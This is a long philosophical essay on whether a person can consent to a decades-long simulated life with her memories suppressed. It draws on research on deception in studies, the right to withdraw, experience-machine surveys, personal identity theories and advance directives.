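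One result suggested that the warning had an effect. Among the warned patients, 30.4 percent of those with the "inexpensive" label took extra pain medication, compared with 12.5 percent of those with the "expensive" label. Among the unwarned patients, the figures were 30 and 34.5 percent. Gogtay and colleagues suspect that warned patients expected the cheap pill to fail. That doesn't fit the data very well, since with the "inexpensive" label, warned patients took extra medication about as often as unwarned ones. The unusual figure is the 12.5 percent for warned patients with the "expensive" label, which the team could not explain. It may be chance, as this was a secondary measure and the difference was only just significant.

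None of the warned participants in either experiment refused to take part, although Wendler expected people who hate being deceived to avoid such studies. Perhaps few people hate it that much, or perhaps the patients in Mumbai trusted their doctors, as some of them said. The warning didn't make people feel better about the deception. In Mumbai, 78 percent of the warned patients and 81 percent of the others said that they didn't feel hurt, cheated or taken for granted. But most people who were warned were glad of it. In Mumbai, 84 percent of the warned patients were glad, and 63 percent of the unwarned ones thought that the researchers could have told them. In the cream experiment, thirteen of the twenty warned participants clearly preferred to have known, while only three of the twenty unwarned ones wished that they had.

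These tests matter less to a creator than to a psychologist. A psychologist has to keep her warning vague because the subject will remember it during the study. Mara will have forgotten hers, so the creator could describe the deception to her in full without affecting how the inhabitant behaves. The creator would therefore have no scientific reason to give Mara only the standard wording about "certain aspects".

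### Whether agreement removes the wrong

People often agree to be fooled. The audience at a magic show pays to be deceived and doesn't complain afterwards. Poker is another example, which *Honesty in Human Subject Research* explains in terms of a right not to be deceived. Players give up that right regarding the cards in each other's hands, so bluffing isn't dishonest, but hiding a spare card up a sleeve is, because nobody agreed to that. On this account, agreement removes the wrong completely, but only for the deceptions it covers.

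The same paper therefore calls the usual warning promising but too general. A person who accepts that "certain aspects" are false hasn't given up her right in any area she could name. The paper suggests that researchers specify the area, for example by saying that they may deceive people only about how well a pill works. It also suggests listing the possibilities without saying which one applies, as placebo trials already do. Mara's agreement is more specific than either.

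In *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, Steve Clarke (1999) offers a different defense for cases where the subject can't know the details. He compares her to a shopper who tries a new food without understanding the ingredients, because she trusts the agency that regulates it. Suppose the subject's Aunt Mabel knows her well and wants the best for her. The researcher explains the whole study to Aunt Mabel, who then tells the subject only whether she would advise taking part. Clarke calls the resulting agreement indirect consent. The subject lacks the usual information, but she has made her own rational decision based on advice she has reason to trust. For subjects without such a relative, he thinks an independent institution could sometimes advise them by saying which types of people a study is likely to harm.

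An adviser would be useful to Mara even though the creator has nothing to hide from her. The full plan for thirty years might be too long for her to read, and she probably couldn't judge whether the memory suppression was safe. The Liverpool interviews suggest that people would welcome this kind of help, since some participants told Dowrick and colleagues that approval from their own doctor, or from another person or organization they valued, would reassure them. But Aunt Mabel's advice is worth having because she knows Mara, and she won't know the inhabitant if the creator gives that woman a different childhood and different tastes.

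The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that deceived people cannot genuinely consent to what the deceiver is doing, because they don't know what it is. This is a reason to think that agreeing in advance to be deceived can't count as consent. Cherek's subjects could agree to play a game, but they couldn't agree to play against a machine while believing it was a person.

Wendler has a partial reply. Nobody who joins a study knows everything about it, and ignorance of a detail doesn't usually make consent invalid. He sees no reason why a false belief about the detail should be worse than no belief, provided that the detail wouldn't have affected the person's decision and that she has accepted the use of deception. This seems right for details that are irrelevant to her, but someone else has to judge which details those are.

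Another philosopher, Tom Dougherty, has examined what follows if the judgment is wrong. Writing about people who lie to get sex, he argues that consent is not valid when the lie conceals a deal-breaker, anything that would have led the other person to refuse, even if most people would not have cared about it. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* applies much the same reasoning to review boards. A researcher can't answer an upset subject by saying that no reasonable person would mind, because the point of asking was to find out whether this person minded.

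Together these arguments suggest that a general warning removes the wrong for most laboratory subjects and only makes it less likely for the rest. The woman who objects to computer games has still done something she would have refused to do, even if she signed a form saying that parts of the description were false. Her signature gives the researcher a better excuse, but it doesn't show that she agreed to play the game.

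Mara can avoid this problem if she has enough time and asks enough questions, but some possible deal-breakers are easy to overlook. She might not think to ask whether the creator will sell recordings of her life or keep a copy of the inhabitant running after she wakes. She might refuse if she knew that the husband she will love for twenty years has no experiences. If the creator tells her about these things and she still agrees, it has not deceived her, so there is no wrong to the entrant for the agreement to remove.

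### What kind of lie a simulated world is

In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers asked ordinary people about cases in which one person gets another's agreement by lying, involving surgery, sex, medical research and other matters. Most said that the victim had still consented, which is not what philosophers usually say. They saw less consent when the lie concerned the basic nature of what the victim was agreeing to. On this view, a patient who has an operation because the surgeon lied about a side issue has still agreed to it, unlike a patient who thinks she is having a different operation.

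Her findings describe how people use the idea of consent, and people might be using it badly. But the distinction is helpful here because it applies differently to the entrant and the inhabitant. The entrant knows the basic nature of what she is agreeing to, thirty years in a computed world. The inhabitant is wrong about that, and no false belief could be much more basic.

Many of the inhabitant's own decisions could still count as consensual despite this. If she buys a house, she gets a place to live, with the rooms and garden she expected. If she becomes a physicist, she may spend her career discovering rules that a programmer chose, when she thought she was learning how the universe works. Marriage is harder to classify. If her husband is conscious, she has married roughly the sort of being she thought she was marrying. If he isn't, the lie concerns the basic nature of the marriage, and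 most participants in Sommers's studies would presumably doubt that she had consented.

The comparison with games and magic shows also fails here. A poker player knows throughout the game that the others may be bluffing, and the audience at a magic show knows throughout the trick that it is a trick. The inhabitant is more like a man who wanders into a theater by mistake and is horrified to see someone sawing a woman in half. Nobody would tell him that he has no complaint because the audience bought tickets. Unlike him, Mara did agree in advance, but the inhabitant has forgotten agreeing and is just as horrified.

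A longer deception makes this worse. One Liverpool doctor imagined that someone might tolerate a deceptive drug trial for a couple of weeks but not for two months. Patients in the same study tended to want their own doctor to know about the deception, because they thought the doctor could then protect them. The doctors preferred not to know, so that they could stay honest with their patients. The patients' view seems better suited to a simulation, where somebody outside has to look after the inhabitant's interests in the matter because she can't.

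### A consent statement for Mara

For variant A, in which the creator suppresses Mara's memories and later restores them, an honest statement might read as follows. The italicized last paragraph contains promises she would probably want but the creator can't honestly make.

> You will live for thirty years in a computed world. Outside, this will take three days.
>
> Before you go in, we will suppress your memories, including your memory of this agreement, and give you memories of a past that never happened. You will think that the world around you is the ordinary one. That belief will be false, and we will have caused it.
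>
> You should expect grief, illness and fear as well as happiness. You will fear death more than you need to, because you will not know that you are going to wake.
>
> We do not know whether the other people in that world will be conscious. You may spend years loving someone who feels nothing.
>
> You will not be able to ask us to stop, because you will not know that we exist.
>
> A committee with no stake in our work has read our full plan and compared it with this statement. You may also choose someone you trust to read the plan and advise you. After thirty years we will end the simulation and tell you what we did and why.
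>
> *You may leave whenever you like. This statement covers every serious risk. You will get all your memories back. You will be glad that you agreed. The woman who lives these thirty years will have agreed to them.*

The promise that she may leave is the one that the Common Rule requires and that her bargain makes false.

A committee can vouch for the risks of an hour in a laboratory because researchers have run many similar hours, but nobody has run Mara's thirty years before. A trial run would need its own inhabitant, so the creator faces the problem Wendler found in Fleming's method, that the only way to measure the harm is to risk causing it. Events will also depend on the inhabitant's decisions. The creator can honestly say what kinds of misfortune the world contains and roughly how common they are, but the committee can't vouch for more than that.

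The creator can promise to try to restore her memories. If the attempt fails, she will be in variant B, which she didn't choose, and the statement should cover what would happen then. The promise to explain everything afterwards is easier to keep, since the creator only has to keep operating for three days.

No creator can know that Mara will be glad of the bargain. Worse, a creator that can edit memories could make her glad, so promising that she will be might give it a reason to interfere. It should instead promise to leave her feelings about the bargain alone.

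The final sentence in italics is true of Mara, who will have agreed and whose signature the committee could produce. Whether it is also true of the inhabitant depends on whether an agreement still belongs to someone who has lost every trace of it, and the creator can't settle that by stating in a form that the inhabitant has agreed.

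## What is lost when the agreement is forgotten

The main difference between authorized deception and a simulated life is whether the person remembers agreeing to be deceived. A student who has read that the researchers misdescribed parts of a study can wonder whether the other player is real, and she can leave if she dislikes the session. As far as the inhabitant of Mara's simulated life knows, she never agreed to anything, so she has no reason to be on guard and nobody to tell that she has had enough.

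The creator still has a record of the agreement and must keep its promises, much as a bank must honor a deposit that the customer has forgotten. But an agreement also protects the person who makes it, and most of that protection depends on her remembering it.

### What the inhabitant can no longer do

If a session turns unpleasant, a subject who remembers a warning can tell herself that some of what upsets her may be staged. An inhabitant who has forgotten the agreement cannot tell herself this at a funeral in the simulation.

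The inhabitant also can't report harm to anyone responsible for it. A laboratory subject whose hands are shaking can tell the experimenter, who may stop, call a doctor or change the procedure for the next person. The inhabitant can complain only to people in her own world. If she tells her doctor and the doctor is part of the program, nobody hears it unless the creator is listening. She also can't report the harm the deception does, because she can't recognize that harm without knowing about the deception. For example, if she fears death more than she needs to, she will assume that everyone feels the same.

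People sometimes change their minds about an agreement even when nothing has gone wrong. Over thirty years the inhabitant might come to think that nobody should deceive another person for so long, and even campaign against experiments that involve such deception. She would then refuse Mara's bargain, but she can't object to it because she doesn't know it exists.

Surgery is different, even though a patient under general anesthetic also can't withdraw and few people think this cancels her consent. She feels nothing during the operation, which usually lasts a few hours, and she normally wakes up remembering that she agreed to it. The inhabitant is conscious for thirty years, has opinions about how her life is going, and has forgotten that she agreed to the simulation.

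### What the right to withdraw is for

Nearly every code of research ethics gives subjects a right to withdraw, but little had been written about why when Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010) looked for a justification in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*. They understand the right as one to leave without penalty or loss of benefits the subject would otherwise have. They don't think it follows from the fact that subjects are doing researchers a favor, since someone who offers to help a friend move a bureau shouldn't let go of it halfway down the stairs, even though he had no duty to offer.

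They also reject the argument from continual consent, which holds that a research subject must keep agreeing at every moment, as people having sex must. If every commitment worked this way, a furniture maker who promised a hotel 500 beds by June 1 could never owe a penalty for failing to deliver them. Anyone who relies on continual consent therefore has to show that research is more like sex than like a contract to supply beds. That may be hard to show for a laboratory study, but it is easier for a simulated life, which takes up everything the inhabitant feels and does for thirty years.

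Schaefer and Wertheimer instead give five reasons for the right, and Mara's case is stronger than a laboratory subject's on at least three of them:

- **Unequal information:** Researchers know far more about a study than its subjects do. The inhabitant doesn't even know there is a study.
- **Uncertainty:** The burdens of a study are hard to predict and vary from person to person. Nobody has lived Mara's thirty years before.
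- **Hedging:** Researchers can recruit extra people in case some drop out, but a subject can't spread her risk over many trials. A creator running a thousand simulations can afford a few disasters, while each inhabitant has one life.
- **The body:** Society gives people's bodies special protection. A mind running on a computer may have no body to protect, though control over a whole mind seems at least as serious as an unwanted needle.
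- **Public trust:** The right reassures people that researchers won't mistreat them. People considering an offer like Mara's would want the same reassurance.

Philosophers disagree about whether a subject can give up the right to withdraw. Chwang (2008) argues against treating it as a right that nobody can waive, and *Research Participation and the Right to Withdraw* (2005) argues that competent people who have consented need not keep an unconditional right to leave. Schaefer and Wertheimer leave the question open. They point out that a minimum wage law would protect nobody if workers could waive it, and that a right to withdraw might be just as useless if researchers could ask subjects to waive it.

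But they also describe a case in which a waiver looks sensible. Patients want an experimental treatment that they can get only in a trial, and the trial is worthless unless they fill in a questionnaire one, six and twelve months after the last dose. The researchers ask each patient for a deposit, which she loses if she doesn't fill in the questionnaire. CU Anschutz's *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?* (2021) summarizes a related argument by Warren Capell, Matthew Wynia and co-authors that researchers may make passive follow-up mandatory if they tell participants in advance.

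These exceptions apply when researchers have little left to do to the subject, but Mara would be waiving the right before anything had happened to her. She would also be giving up the ability to leave at all, not just the right to leave without paying compensation. Schaefer and Wertheimer take it as settled that researchers can't physically force anyone to finish a trial, and they note that American law doesn't ordinarily make people do what they promised, though it may make them pay compensation.

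Her never asking to leave doesn't show that she stays willingly, because the creator removed the knowledge that would have let her ask. A waiver is much easier to accept for the pleasant week by the sea, since little there would make her want to leave.

### Subjunctive consent

If the inhabitant can't refuse, perhaps it is enough that she wouldn't. This is the idea behind Yudkowsky's subjunctive consent. Let T be the length of the simulated life in the inhabitant's own time, which for Mara is thirty years. Subjunctive consent then holds on one condition:

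> For every moment t from 0 to T, if the inhabitant learned the truth at t, she would choose to return.

She would have to forget again when she returned, since a life in which she knew the truth would be a different life. The condition must also hold at every moment, so it fails if there is any moment when she would refuse. If she would have refused on the night after a funeral in year twelve, the creator did not have her subjunctive consent that night, even if she would have agreed again by spring.

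Taken literally, this may be too strict. Runners near the end of a marathon often badly want to stop, and many are later glad they didn't. So a creator might count only refusals that would last for some time, such as a week. That seems reasonable if the period is short and Mara chooses it herself, but it means the inhabitant could spend a week in a life she would reject.

By 2001 Yudkowsky thought his own example failed. He wrote that an ordinary Buffy with no memory of the outside wouldn't consent to being stuck in "her horrible world". He now allowed complete ignorance only for a personality that would consent and be willing to reload its true memories afterwards. He thought he might be one of the few historical people who would agree to "exist and hurt and be effectively annihilated at the end", but only for a very strong reason.

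**Whose values decide.** In his first post, Yudkowsky left open what "knowing the truth" and "you" consist of, and how the fan and Buffy blend. Suppose the creator restores all of Mara's memories in year twelve and asks whether she wants to go back. She will probably say yes, because she has the values that led her to agree originally. But if Mara's values always decide, the condition adds little to her original agreement, except that she can now consider how the life is going.

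If the creator explains the facts but restores no memories, the inhabitant will decide by her own values, and she may think of Mara as a stranger who signed something. A blend of the two women would include both their values, but the creator would have to choose the proportions and could probably choose them to get the answer it wanted. The inhabitant's values should count most because she would live through the years in question, but she should still hear why Mara agreed.

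The creator can also influence the answer by choosing the inhabitant's character. Choosing someone brave and curious seems fair, but a creator that made her especially fond of being simulated would satisfy the condition at every moment without protecting her from anything.

Telling an inhabitant the truth may change the person being asked to consent. Suppose she is gravely ill in year twenty, and the creator tells her that she will wake up as Mara in ten years. Enormously relieved, she agrees to go back, but once there she forgets why she was relieved and is terrified again. She agreed, while unafraid, to a life in which she would be afraid. The creator can reduce this problem by reminding her, before she answers, that the fear will return. The truth can also shock a contented woman into refusing a life she would have gone on enjoying.

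The inhabitant's answer also depends on how much of the truth she hears. If she has a six-year-old daughter, she might return at once for the child's sake. If the creator then adds that the daughter has no experiences, the inhabitant might refuse or be unable to believe it. The creator can't leave such facts out, because they are deal-breakers for the inhabitant, just as they could have been for Mara.

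A creator relying on hypothetical consent must judge, without asking the inhabitant, whether she would agree if she knew the truth. It could try to predict her answer from her behavior, or have a simulated researcher ask her about an imaginary person in her position. Copying her, telling the copy the truth and seeing what it chose would give better evidence, but the copy might refuse, and the creator would then be responsible for a frightened mind that wanted to leave. The most reliable method is to tell the inhabitant herself, but any consent she then gave would be actual rather than hypothetical.

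### People who imagine learning the truth

Felipe de Brigard (2010) already put this questionnaire to undergraduates in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* They were asked to imagine that a Mr. Smith rings their doorbell on a Saturday morning and tells them that neurophysiologists plugged them into an experience machine by mistake. A computer program designed to give them pleasure has produced their whole life so far, and they can return to their real life or remain connected. Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, quotes the condition for staying: "we'll remove the memories of this conversation taking place". Those who stayed would therefore forget the disclosure, as Mara's inhabitant would.

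One group was told nothing about their real life. Another was told that they were really in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) gives the size of the groups.

Dan Weijers thought people might favor whichever life they already had, so in his 2014 tests he asked participants to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. Whichever life he picks, he "will have no memory of this choice" and will think he is in reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reprinted this wording and tested a version in which both lives would be equally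 happy.

| Test | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard: already in the machine, no details of real life | 24 | 54 percent |
| De Brigard: real life is in prison | 24 | 13 percent |
| De Brigard: real life is in Monaco | 24 | 50 percent |
| Weijers, 2014: whether to enter Nozick's original machine | 79 | 84 percent |
| Weijers, 2014: advice to Boris, with more enjoyment in the machine | 82 | 45.5 percent |
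| Rowland: advice to Boris, with equal happiness | 81 | Over 90 percent |
| Weijers, 2018: whether to enter a more enjoyable machine for good | 140 | 58 percent |
| Weijers, 2018: the same, but friends and family have already entered their own machines | 101 | 32 percent |

De Brigard's test is the closest to subjunctive consent. About half of the first group would have failed the condition the first time anyone asked them, even though the program was designed to please them. With only 24 people in the group, the true share who would leave could plausibly be about 35 to 72 percent. In a follow-up, Mr. Smith added that life outside was "not at all like" the life they had experienced. Ross reports that 59 percent then chose to stay.

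De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they know, whether it is real or virtual, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) again uses this bias, along with risk aversion, to challenge the idea that people value reality itself. Weijers estimated that evening out the status quo between the two options in the Boris case moved answers by 12 percentage points. He later suggested that much of the effect might come from people's relationships, since someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows. His 2018 results support this, with acceptance of the machine rising from 42 to 68 percent when staying out no longer meant staying with friends and family.

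Both explanations make it harder to treat the inhabitant's yes as approval of what the creator did. She may want to go back because it is the only life she remembers, or because her husband and daughter are there. These can be good reasons for returning. But the creator gave her that life and, in a sense, that family, and someone with no other home will often choose to stay in a place where nobody should have put her. The prison results are similar, since 87 percent chose the machine when the alternative was a cell. A creator who wanted the inhabitant to return could describe Mara's life outside as a bad one.

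Rowland's result is less encouraging for the creator. When the machine offered no extra happiness, 73 of the 81 people told Boris to choose reality. They couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which may have inflated the figure, though Rowland found that only one of the 73 would have wanted that option. Mara likewise has no promise that her thirty years will be happier than ordinary life.

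None of these tests measured subjunctive consent exactly. De Brigard's participants were in the machine by mistake, and someone who learned that she had chosen to be there might answer differently. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that people in such experiments only imagine the choice, without the feelings they would have if they faced it. His objection matters more here than in the debate about whether reality is valuable. In that debate, one reply is that calmer people make better judges, but a creator relying on subjunctive consent has to know what this inhabitant would choose while upset. Still, the surveys suggest that a creator can't assume the inhabitant would say yes.

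### Substitutes for withdrawal

**Scheduled exits.** In Nozick's thought experiment, the user leaves the tank every two years to choose again. Mara's creator could similarly restore her memories every two years, ask whether she wants to continue, and suppress them again if she does. Over thirty years, there would be fourteen reviews, from year 2 to year 28. Even if each took ten hours, Nozick's maximum, they would add less than six days to the three Mara expected to spend.

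Suppose she has a 95 percent chance of renewing at each review, and suppose the answers are independent, meaning that her answer at one review doesn't affect the chances at another. The probability that she passes all fourteen is 0.95 multiplied by itself fourteen times:

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

If an inhabitant has a 95 percent chance of renewing each time they are asked, and each answer is independent, they have only about an even chance of finishing the thirty years. Real answers probably wouldn't be independent, because someone who likes the life in year ten will probably like it in year twelve. If each person gave the same answer every time, 95 percent would finish. But if the answers are independent, a bargain without exits can hide the fact that about half of the people who completed it would have left at some point if anyone had asked.

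One drawback of the reviews is that Mara has to learn fourteen times that the people she loves may not be conscious. When Weijers asked people about Nozick's two-year tank, 9 percent of those who refused said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". Two years is also a long time to wait if things go badly in the first month.

Mara could appoint an outside guardian to watch over the inhabitant and end the simulation if necessary. Patients in the Liverpool interviews wanted their own doctors to play a similar part. The creator can pause the simulation whenever the guardian needs to think or sleep, and the inhabitant won't notice. Without pauses, the simulation runs so fast that a guardian who slept for eight hours would miss more than three years. The guardian must be independent of the creator and must see everything relevant, which means that someone will be watching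 the inhabitant's private life without her knowledge. Mara can agree to that, but she should be told beforehand.

A guardian can see that the inhabitant is miserable more easily than he can tell whether she would want to leave. He might want to rescue a woman who is exhausted from caring for a sick child but would be horrified to lose that child. He might also fail to rescue a woman who seems content but whose deepest belief is that a life should not rest on a lie.

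**Preset stopping thresholds.** Mara and the creator could agree that the simulation will pause if the inhabitant has severe pain for more than two days, or spends a month wishing she were dead. A computer can check these conditions continuously, so it won't miss a bad year that passes in the simulation while a guardian sleeps. The thresholds partly replace the right to stop in the Nuremberg Code's ninth point. But they reflect what Mara thought beforehand she could bear, and they can't detect a change of mind that causes no distress. Crossing one should pause the simulation for a conversation with the inhabitant rather than end it, because she may be in great pain and still want to stay.

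The creator could set up an exit signal that works even if the inhabitant doesn't know she can leave. It could give her a recurring dream in which someone offers her a door, and treat walking through it as a request to leave. Or it could respond to a phrase that desperate people in her world often use. However, people walk through doors in dreams for all sorts of reasons, and someone who says she can't go on may be talking about her job. She can't decide to withdraw by doing something whose meaning she doesn't know, but the signal is useful as another reason to pause the simulation and ask her.

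These substitutes work best together. The thresholds and the signal can detect a crisis quickly, the guardian can investigate it, and a scheduled exit gives the inhabitant a chance to change her mind even without a crisis. None of them replaces remembering the warning, which would let her know that her world might be simulated.

### Asking again after erasing a refusal

All of these arrangements eventually depend on asking someone a question and accepting the answer. Memory erasure makes it easy to cheat. Suppose a woman has only a 20 percent chance of saying yes to a simulated life. She refuses, and the creator erases her memory of the offer and makes it again. If the answers are independent, she refuses all five of five offers with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The probability that she agrees at least once is therefore:

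1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A creator who erases a being's memory of each refusal, asks again, and records only the first yes has manufactured her consent. She may still have understood the offer perfectly and agreed sincerely, without being forced, and her record will look the same as that of someone who agreed immediately.

Treating her answers as independent is again a simplification. If the creator restored her to exactly the same state and repeated exactly the same conversation, she might give the same answer each time. The creator would then have a reason to vary the conversation until it found the wording, hour or mood in which she said yes. This would be worse than getting a yes by chance, because the creator would learn how to get past her objections.

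The creator could ruin the scheduled exits in the same way, by secretly repeating the question once whenever Mara refused. Her chance of continuing past each review would rise from 95 percent to 99.75 percent, and her chance of continuing past all fourteen would rise from 49 percent to about 97 percent.

Researchers may sometimes ask a subject to reconsider. Schaefer and Wertheimer think that giving someone reasons to stay in a study generally respects her autonomy, but they warn that persuasion can become more like bullying when one side has more knowledge or status. A subject who remembers refusing can at least say that she has already answered. Mara can't know whether she has already refused, even when she signs, because she may have turned the creator down four times that morning and forgotten.

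An independent body should therefore record every offer and every answer before the creator erases anything, and Mara should be able to read the whole record before she signs. A refusal should stand for a period fixed in advance, and the creator should not be able to erase her memory of it. At a scheduled exit, a refusal should take effect immediately, and Mara should keep her memories.

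## Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

Suppose a complete record shows that Mara received one offer and, after a month of questions, said yes. In year twelve the inhabitant comes home from a funeral, and someone shows her the page with Mara's signature. She might reasonably ask what this stranger's promise has to do with her. The creator can reply that she is Mara, but philosophers disagree about whether she would be. Even if she is, that may not settle whether the promise binds her, because people have only limited authority over their own later lives.

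### Whether the inhabitant is Mara

"The same person" here means one person rather than two, so a woman can change beyond recognition and still be the same person. The easiest case to start with is the slow version of Mara's bargain, in which the simulation uses her own brain and takes thirty years of outside time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) sets out the usual reading of John Locke, on which a person today is the same as some past person if and only if she remembers that person's thoughts and experiences. Locke called "person" a forensic term because he wanted his account to settle who deserves reward or punishment for what. The inhabitant remembers nothing of Mara's life, so on this account she isn't Mara.

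But variant A, in which the creator restores Mara's memories at the end, leads to a contradiction. Let M be Mara before she goes in, I the inhabitant, and W the woman who wakes with two lives to remember:

- W remembers M's life, so W = M.
- W remembers I's life, so W = I.
- It follows that M = I. But I remembers nothing of M's life, so M ≠ I.

Thomas Reid made the same objection in 1785. His example was an old general who remembers capturing the enemy's flag as an officer but has forgotten stealing apples as a boy, although he still remembered the theft when he captured the flag.

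Later philosophers repaired Locke's account by counting indirect links, so that a chain of overlapping memories is enough. In variant A, a chain runs from Mara to the woman who wakes, and from her back to the inhabitant. This rescues the creator's claim, but oddly, whether the inhabitant is Mara in year twelve now depends on whether the creator restores the memories in year thirty. If the attempt fails, she was never Mara, though nothing about year twelve would have been different. In variant B, the creator deletes the memories, so there is no such chain.

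Derek Parfit (1973) counted more than memories as direct links between stages of a life. He included the links between an intention and the later act, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. Connectedness means that such links hold, and it comes in degrees, while continuity is a chain of them. He later defined two stages as strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct links as hold from one day to the next in the lives of nearly all actual people. On his account, a later person is Mara if an overlapping chain of strong connections runs from Mara to that person and nobody else has an equal claim.

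Nobody knows how to count these links, but invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose 1,000 links normally hold from one day to the next, so the threshold is 500. If 400 of Mara's links are memories of her past, erasing them leaves 600, and the woman who wakes up in the simulation on the first morning is still Mara. If the creator also removes another 300 by changing her temperament, tastes and religion, only 300 remain and she is no longer Mara.

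The threshold also makes the answer depend on how fast the creator works. Suppose the creator replaces a tenth of what is left of Mara's psychology every night for thirty nights. Each morning she keeps 90 percent of the previous day's links, so the chain never breaks, but by the end only about 4 percent of her original psychology remains (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If the creator made the same change in a single night, the chain would break. The inhabitant would be just as unlike Mara either way, which suggests that Mara's right to decide for the inhabitant can't depend on whether the chain holds.

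A third group of philosophers holds that each of us is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives Bernard Williams's example of Charlie, who loses his memories and gets those of Guy Fawkes. On the organism view, he is still Charlie. By the same reasoning, the inhabitant of the slow simulation is still Mara, however much of her mind the creator replaces.

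The answer reverses at the speed the creator actually offers. The inhabitant's mind runs on a computer, while the organism that is Mara lies unconscious for three days. The organism view allows for people who aren't organisms, so the inhabitant could be a person, but she couldn't be Mara. In variant A, Mara would wake with apparent memories of somebody else's life. The computer complicates psychological accounts too. Sydney Shoemaker thought a person could survive having her mental states copied from one brain to another, but Peter Unger disagreed.

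| Is the inhabitant Mara? | Memories suppressed, then restored | Memories deleted | Memories deleted and character changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke, counting chains of memory | Yes, if the restoration works | No | No |
| Parfit | Yes, if enough of her character survives | Yes, if enough of her character survives | No, if the change is large and sudden |
| Organism view, simulation on her own brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
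| Organism view, simulation on a computer | No | No | No |

### What the answer would settle

If the inhabitant is Mara, her earlier decision could bind her in some ways. A woman who takes out a mortgage at thirty owes the payments at forty, whatever she now thinks of the house. She would owe them even if an accident had destroyed her memory of signing. But the bank has to tell her about the debt, and she can sell the house and move. Similarly, Mara's signature could oblige her to pay the creator's fee, but it wouldn't follow that she has to go on living the life.

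One of Parfit's examples seems to help the creator more. A young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. When he does ask her to revoke it in middle age, Parfit thinks she might see herself as bound to the young man and feel that the older one can't release her.

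The older man is competent, so a creator could claim the same loyalty to Mara. But the wife can think this way only by treating her husband as if he were two people. If the creator treats Mara and the inhabitant as two people, it can explain why the inhabitant can't cancel the promise, but it can no longer say that the inhabitant consented, and a promise to Mara doesn't give it permission to deceive someone else. The young Russian was also giving away land, whereas Mara signed away someone's knowledge of her own situation for thirty years.

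One person can also have authority over another. Parents decide for small children, and courts appoint guardians for adults who can't manage their affairs. Parents and guardians have this authority because the people in their care can't decide well for themselves, which isn't true of the inhabitant.

### Margo's instructions

Medicine has a long-running dispute about an earlier self's authority. In an advance directive, a patient says how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual legal view is that doctors should follow the directive if there is one. If there isn't, whoever decides for the patient should choose what she would have wanted or, if that can't be determined, what serves her general interests.

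In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin defended a right he called precedent autonomy, under which a person's earlier competent choice governs after she has lost the ability to make such choices. He tested it with the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She painted much the same picture every day, turned the pages of mystery novels apparently at random and seemed very happy. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that years earlier she had signed a directive asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He thought they should obey it and let her die.

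One of his two main arguments was that Margo had lost the capacity for autonomy, which he defined as the ability to act on one's own real preferences, convictions, character or sense of self. A person can have trouble with complicated medical decisions and still have this capacity. The inhabitant has it in full, since she chooses a career, keeps or loses a religious faith and decides whom to marry. This argument therefore gives Mara no authority over her.

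Dworkin's other argument doesn't depend on incompetence. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether the things one values come about. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake after he has died. Mara might have believed that a life without serious loss is shallow. The creator could then say that the simulation serves a critical interest of hers, even though the inhabitant has never heard of it.

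But the inhabitant has critical interests too. She may care very much that her work discovers something true about the universe, or that her daughter's love is real. Dworkin thought that people's most important interests are the ones they define for themselves. Both women have defined such interests, but only the inhabitant has to live through the thirty years, so the remaining argument gives Mara at most an equal claim.

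Dworkin's critics disagree about how much a patient must have lost before her earlier wishes take over. Rebecca Dresser says that decisions can affect only the present and the future, so doctors should ask what is best for the patient in front of them. Agnieszka Jaworska says that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's still value things, such as their families, but are too confused to act on those values. She thinks their current values should count, and that others should help them act on them. Seana Shiffrin thinks a patient's current wishes should count if she can still exercise her will and so control some of what happens to her. The inhabitant meets all of these standards, so the critics' arguments apply here despite their disagreement.

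Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock considered a patient who changes so much that she becomes a different individual. If the successor is no longer a person, they thought, the earlier self has "something like a property right" over what happens to it, much as people have a say over their own corpses. If the successor is still a person, letting someone else run her affairs would violate her rights. Some philosophers doubt that dementia ever produces a new individual who is still a person. Deleting someone's memories and changing her character might produce one, and then Mara would have no more right to make commitments for the inhabitant than for her neighbor.

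A patient's directive also guides decisions that the patient can no longer make. If Margo gets pneumonia, somebody has to decide whether to treat it, and the only alternative to following her directive is to rely on other people's judgments about her. But the inhabitant could decide for herself after an hour's explanation, which the creator is keeping from her. Mara's claim is therefore much weaker than a patient's.

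The creator's best reply is that the inhabitant may still have a desire that has been suppressed. The central claim of *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* is that respecting someone's autonomy means honoring only the desires she has now. A sleeping woman still wants to finish her novel, even though she isn't thinking about it. In variant A, the inhabitant may still want the simulated life in the same way, because her desire for it is stored and will return. In variant B, that desire is gone. The comparison is fair but limited, because someone in a dreamless sleep forms no new plans, while the inhabitant spends thirty years forming them.

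*Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that a directive loses authority as the psychological connection between the signer and the patient weakens. This is another reason to expect Mara's claim to fade with time. Her claim would be strongest on the first morning, when the inhabitant has hardly begun a life of her own, and weaker in year twenty-five, when the inhabitant has most to lose.

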